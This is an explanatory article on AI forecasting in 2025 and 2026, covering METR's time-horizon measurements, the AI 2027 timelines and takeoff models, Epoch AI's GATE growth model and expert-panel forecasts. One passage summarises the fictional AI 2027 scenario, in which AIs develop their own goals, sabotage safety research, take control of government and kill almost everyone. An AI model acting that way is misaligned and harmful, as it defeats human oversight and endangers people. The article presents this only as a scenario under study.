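# AI forecasting in 2025: AI 2027, METR time horizons and lengthening timelines

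## What forecasters were predicting, and METR's measure of task length

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all of a programmer's work, and how quickly it will improve after that. In 2025 researchers measured trends in what AI systems could do, built simulation models, and collected judgements from experts and experienced forecasters. They could also compare their expectations with the new AI systems that were regularly released.

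Forecasters call such an estimate a timeline. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, and people who quote it tend to give either its mode or its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do almost all intellectual work about as well as human experts) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is the end of 2030. Most timelines have a median later than their mode, because AGI could be delayed for decades but can't arrive earlier than now.

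At the start of 2025, the heads of several AI companies expected AGI, or something like it, within a few years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the same month that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. Elon Musk of xAI had written in December that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. They made these statements soon after the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

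Academics had given much later dates. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median date was 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when machines could fully take over every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

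All of these were opinions, and nobody could check most of them for years. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, offered a quantity that researchers could measure every few months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rate the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR keeps up to date.

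The 170 tasks came from three sets. HCAST supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is one of the shortest. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The oldest models couldn't complete any task in either set, so the team wrote 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. With these, the researchers could place GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as the models of 2025.

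METR then timed people doing the tasks. For the two longer sets, it hired contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and on HCAST it paid them bonuses for success and speed. The contractors made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. METR's own staff timed the one-step tasks. The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable timing and estimated the length themselves. On RE-Bench, they fixed the length at eight hours and set the threshold for success at the average score people reached in about that time.

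Each model made about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked every attempt. The researchers turned the marks into passes and failures and fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope fitted separately for each model. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0), or one half. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and it falls more steeply when β is larger.

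Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizon in the paper, given as around 50 minutes in the summary and 59 in the detailed results. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a slope β close to 1, and at β = 1 the formula reduces to h / (h + t). The predicted chance of success on a four-hour task is then 59 / (59 + 240), or about 20%.

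A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and where it led

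Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizons doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizons were several times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues also found that repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for much of the growth in horizons.

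The trend may have sped up in 2024. Models from that year alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, though there were few of them. The team also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, with a doubling time of around 70 days. They distrusted this faster rate. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they fell furthest below contractors' actual times on the easiest problems, which makes early models look worse and growth look faster. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024. The two figures for 2024, 104 and 185 days, show how unsteady a one-year trend is, and forecasters spent much of 2025 arguing over whether the faster pace would last.

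The argument mattered because the date of any distant milestone depends mostly on the doubling time. METR used a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as its milestone, about the time a new employee needs to become useful. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in the summer of 2029, four and a half years after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each takes four months, it gets there in the late summer of 2027. An error in the starting point changes the date much less. If the true horizon in early 2025 was 25 minutes, the slower trend needs one more doubling and reaches the milestone seven months later.

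Extrapolating the long-run trend gave Kwa and colleagues a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. On the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They stressed that these ranges covered only noise in the past data, not the larger uncertainties of whether the trend would change and whether it held for real work. They also noted that an exponential trend cannot continue all the way to AGI. An AI that can do every task an expert can, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such a system arrives, growth must become faster than exponential first.

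The graph became very influential. The AI Futures Project used time horizons in its AI 2027 model and called METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### Objections and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. A program can mark all of them, a single mistake does serious harm in only a few, and none involves working with other people. METR tested how much this matters by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or a limited resource. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so METR replies that real work may lower the horizon without slowing its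 growth. The test included no very messy tasks, though. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. On issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed to solve it in any of 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day. Another reason for caution is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers down.

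Evidence from late 2026 still supports the complaint. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, the horizons expected from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the expected horizons from scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR measurements, and the conversion may be off, though only a very large error would close the gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is a more serious problem for METR than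 the gap, because it concerns how fast horizons are growing.

Long tasks were also scarce, with only 14 of the original 170 taking people eight hours or more. This hardly mattered while the best model's horizon was 50 minutes, but it had become important by the end of 2025. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. A critic pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that a model could gain a lot by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. METR had answered part of this in its original paper, noting that an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all models together, so the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

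The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The available data could not show whether more skilled people timed the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's paper acknowledges that its contractors varied in skill and that counting only successes probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

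Short tasks distort the measure in a different way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may be partly due to how the human times were measured. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

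Because the slope β is free, a better model can also get a lower score. Suppose tasks come in two lengths, one hour and four hours. Model A passes 60% of the short tasks and 55% of the long ones, while Model B passes 95% and 55%. B is at least as good at both lengths, but A's flatter curve does not reach 50% until nearly 16 hours, while B's reaches it at about 4.4 hours. The reversal arises here because both models still pass more than half of the longest tasks, so their horizons are extrapolated beyond the data. The best models were approaching that condition in 2026. In March of that year, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were growing more sensitive to choices of analysis as models saturated the task set. It had just corrected an error in the fitting procedure, reducing the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changing earlier ones less.

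More long tasks would ease several of these problems, but they are expensive. Getting two successful timings for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the whole 2025 paper. At the paper's rate of $143.61 an hour for an engineer, that would cost about $460,000. Failed attempts would add to the cost, and people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer task sets.

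### The revised task set and the measurements of 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human completion times, and the rest have estimates. The revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, as these 50% horizons in minutes show (95% intervals in brackets).

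| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for the whole period from 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had reused the earliest models' old scores instead of rerunning them. METR attributed the change to new tasks that probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. This modest change in the choice of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a larger shift than any of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses of the human times produced.

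The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally but noted that of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and now expected more than 100, if anyone could measure it. Cotra also doubted that the concept would keep its meaning for such long tasks, because a month-long project breaks down into pieces fairly well, while an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people. An AI that reliably does two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up.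 In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones since 2025, so the new time horizons are not quite comparable with the 50-minute horizon of March 2025.

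METR also tested the models on work that requires judgement, where they did much worse. Newsroom America reported that the models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

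## Simulation models: AI 2027 and the GATE growth model

To predict a date for AGI from METR's trend, forecasters must assume how long a time horizon AGI requires and whether the trend will change once AI does much of AI research. In 2025 two groups built such assumptions into simulations. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, modelled the automation of research inside a single AI company, while Epoch AI modelled the automation of the whole world economy.

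### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a period-by-period story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help. China steals the company's best model early in 2027. OpenBrain automates coding in March, and by December it has AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

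By then the AIs have developed goals of their own, and staff find signs that they are sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues. The AIs design successors that share their goals, come to run government and industry, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the authors had also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

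The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing in 2024 and 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for the earlier milestone of a superhuman coder, the AI that automates OpenBrain's programming, was 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the group finished its timelines model late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The model explains why the group found 2027 plausible, but they didn't use it to choose the date.

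### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder strictly. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI need not be good at deciding which experiments to run.

AI 2027's simpler timelines model extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and the shorter recent ones. Jurkovic put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at 1.5 working months. Lifland thought AI would have to handle real work that takes the best people about six months, which he converted to ten years on METR's scale. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling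 would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

The shape of the curve turns out to matter more than the target. Jurkovic's target is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. At a steady 4.5 months each, AI reaches them in December 2028 and April 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, n doublings take

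4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

and the dates become August 2027 and April 2028. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which costs more than two years on the steady curve but less than eight months on the accelerating one. The formula also never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. On these settings the time horizon is infinite by December 2028.

The full simulation draws each parameter from a range instead of using a single value. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research, so even the "steady" curve bends upwards.

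The other model, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from five of the machine-learning problems in METR's RE-Bench. An S-shaped curve fitted to the best scores over time reaches roughly the level of the best human in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then list what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the pace of 2024. Lifland's median estimates were:

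- 18 months to handle month-long tasks
- 3 months to cope with very large codebases
- 6 months to work without ready-made tests
- 1.4 months to manage several connected projects
- 1.7 months to learn an AI company's specialised work
- 6.9 months to become fast and cheap enough
- 5.5 months for anything the list had missed

These add up to about three and a half years, before accounting for any speed-up from AI. The medians from forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to more than six years. AI 2027 had reasonable data for the task-length and cost estimates, but relied much more on judgement for the others.

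The table gives the median years for a superhuman coder as of April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

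All three set their overall forecasts later than their models' results to allow for influences such as politics and the wider economy. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, and the medians moved to 2029 and 2030.

### From coding to superintelligence in a year

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after coding is automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work. They assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no increase in the computing power used for training, so all the progress comes from better software.

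| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Equal to the best AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Vastly better than the best AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The speed-up grows while the work is under way. If it rises exponentially from a to b, then T years of human research take

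(T / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years

For the first step this gives (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or just under five months. The second step takes between three and four months and the third about two. In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The AI 2027 simulation gives a median of about a year, because it uses wide ranges and includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already as good as the best researcher.

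Halving all the speed-ups would double the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the first one fairly low. They guess that writing code would become about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. The later figures are much less well supported. The factor of 25 is based largely on AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions, and the 80% interval around the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million. For superintelligence itself, the interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

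### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines models. titotal argued that many curves fit METR's past data about equally well, and that AI 2027 had put nearly half its weight on an accelerating curve with little evidence for it. When run backwards from 2025, the model matched earlier time horizons badly and implied implausible past speed-ups from AI. titotal also showed that a graph the AI 2027 team had shared online did not look like the model's typical runs.

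The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces most of the poor fit to a bug in how the code handled AI's growing contribution to research. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and will multiply it by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the multiplier should be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. The response also agrees that the graph was unrepresentative, that one of the arguments for acceleration was wrong, and that the modelers had joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly. They paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

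These and other corrections moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted several of the corrections.

The AI 2027 team still defends the assumption of accelerating growth, and now thinks that 45% was too low. They rely partly on METR's argument that growth must become faster than exponential before AI can match experts at tasks of every length. They also expect later doublings to be easier, because going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires hardly any new skill. METR's argument is sound, but it shows only that growth must accelerate at some stage. The earlier date depends on assuming that the acceleration had begun by March 2025 and that each doubling should be 10% shorter, and the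 argument establishes neither. Lifland has acknowledged that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary.

They also disagreed about how such models should be used. titotal thought that nobody should base major decisions on a model with so little validation, and that precise dates encourage overconfidence. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AGI will come, even an unstated one, when they make decisions such as whether to go to law school. He argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but corrections can move its median by 27 months, so it gives better support to the claim that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility than to the claim that any particular year was likely.

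The AI Futures Project replaced its April models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. By mid-2026, the group judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### How GATE works

In the AI 2027 takeoff model, better software drives the entire takeoff, and the rest of the economy hardly matters. Epoch AI's model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), assumes nearly the opposite. In GATE, AI improves mainly because society spends more on computing power, which it can afford because AI is making it richer. Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software alone cannot cause a rapid takeoff in GATE.

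The model, which Epoch released in March 2025 with Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), runs in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The model multiplies physical computing power by the efficiency of software to get "effective compute". Expanding the supply of chips quickly is very expensive.
2. Some of this compute goes into training AI, and more training allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The share starts at 10% and reaches 100% when training has used 10^36.5 effective operations, about 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. On the default settings nothing changes for the first five orders of magnitude or so. After that, each tenfold increase automates roughly another 15% of tasks.
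3. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. Together with human workers and ordinary capital, they produce the world's output.
4. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in AI, and the loop begins again.

The main brake on growth is that tasks depend on one another. If AI writes software almost for free but people still have to test it by hand, testing limits how much gets finished. Economists call this a Baumol effect. GATE represents it by combining the labour T_i on each task into total effective labour T:

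T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Because ρ is negative, a shortage of labour in some tasks limits total effective labour. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of tasks while human workers stay in their current tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of only about 1.9. If AI does the same for nine tenths of tasks, the factor is about 35. Most of the gain therefore comes as AI takes over the last tasks.

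### What the model produced, and why to distrust it

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, against a recent average of about 3% a year. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though explosive growth of more than 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of them.

Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be right, and tried to lower the model's growth predictions with three changes. They made investors unsure how much AI could automate, stopped AI developers from capturing all the benefits of their research, and prevented workers who lost a task to AI from moving to another. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it became explosive around full automation.

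In GATE's default run, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of its output. The plan for Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, was $500 billion. The model's figure is so high partly because a single planner makes every decision and is certain that AI will eventually do every task. But making investors uncertain and reducing the returns to research only lowered the share of output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho could not say which part of the model was responsible for the high investment, and took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, because the early growth it predicts depends on this spending.

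Epoch AI warns that the results are not its forecasts, and says in the model's documentation that GATE probably predicts poorly close to full automation and afterwards. For instance, the model stops all spending on training once AI can do every human task, although better AI might still do valuable things that no human can. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model also leaves out shortages of training data, competition between AI companies, and the extra difficulty of physical work, for which AI needs robots. These omissions probably make growth look too fast, while leaving out AI's effect on other research, such as medicine or materials, probably makes it look too slow.

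The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, recommended the paper to a good journal but raised several objections. The most serious was that ρ stays fixed throughout the run, although the relationship between workers and AI will change, for example when an AI that assisted experienced staff begins to supervise or replace them. Many of the model's qualitative results, Golub thought, might not hold if ρ changed. Golub also wanted a clearer account of the cost of running large models, and noted that GATE leaves out the new kinds of work that automation may create. The review accepted a planner who maximises everyone's consumption as a reasonable starting point, but objected that real companies ignore both the wider benefits of their research and its dangers.

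### Two per cent in a decade or thirty per cent a year

Other economists expect very little growth from AI. Potlogea and Ho report that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add a total of less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. An economy growing at 30% a year would become almost 14 times as large over the same period.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over. If AI did tasks that account for 5% of the economy's output and cut their cost by 30%, output would rise by about 1.5%, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. GATE assumes that AI will eventually do everything, so the supply of labour can grow as fast as people can build computers. That assumption contributes more to explosive growth than any estimate of how useful AI is on a particular task.

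Bottlenecks also matter, but less than sceptics often suppose. Potlogea and Ho found that even much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in growth in GATE. This holds only if AI can eventually do the tasks that cause the bottleneck. If some essential work always needs people, it will limit output permanently.

The third difference is investment, where each side's view follows from its view of automation. A small gain from AI would not justify spending a large part of world output on it, but the prospect of replacing most human labour might, since the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either way about explosive growth, though they find the confident sceptics, who dominate the economics profession, harder to understand than the confident believers.

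## Expert panels, superforecasters and AI forecasters

AI 2027 and GATE both depend on numbers that their authors had to guess. Other researchers ask many people for forecasts instead of building a model, and check later who was right. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it published the first results on 10 November. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute plans to keep surveying them until 2028.

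### What the LEAP panel expected

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States that year, up from 0.27%, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. By 2040, AI's share of electricity was expected to reach 12%, and drugs discovered by AI were expected to bring in a quarter of the sales of newly approved drugs. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward.

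The median expert expected AI in 2040 to rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity or the car. Company leaders were predicting much larger effects. Dario Amodei had said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

Experts disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter expected AI to account for at least half of new drug sales in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. On the Millennium Prize question, the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 30%.

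Profession explained almost none of this variation. The institute compared its four groups of experts in pairs on each question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. The panel's economists were therefore not noticeably more sceptical than its computer scientists, despite economists' reputation for doubting explosive growth. The result is weaker evidence about staff at the leading AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one.

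Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and tended to expect less progress when they disagreed. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The institute misreported one of its first results by presenting predicted shares of votes as probabilities. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is a capable assistant that rarely has original scientific ideas. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality.

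Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario. Another sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so quickly that everyone picks it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would reasonably answer 23%, although the first expert is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario. Such answers therefore don't reveal the experts' probabilities. Critics raised this problem, including titotal, who had also found the errors in AI 2027's timelines model. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording. One of the report's authors defended the format, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer.

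The scenarios also lacked an option for an expert who expected almost no progress. Such an expert had to count the slow scenario as the nearest match, even though in it AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached that level.

### The panel's AGI forecasts in 2026

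LEAP asked about AGI directly in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

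The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply an overall median in the late 2050s.

The experts rated AI as slightly more important than they had the previous summer. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description grew from 38% to 53%.

The panel's short-term forecasts did badly. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey, from November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33%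 of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed, about five years early, though luck may have helped because it needed to solve only five problems out of 15.

### How accurate human forecasts have been

A longer record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

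| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both overestimated progress in green technology, experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters seem to have expected slower change in both green technology and AI, which made them more accurate than experts on carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

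Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This gives some support to METR's method of extrapolating a measured trend. But accuracy on these questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks, so it can't settle whose predictions about the distant future deserve more trust.

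People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
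|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
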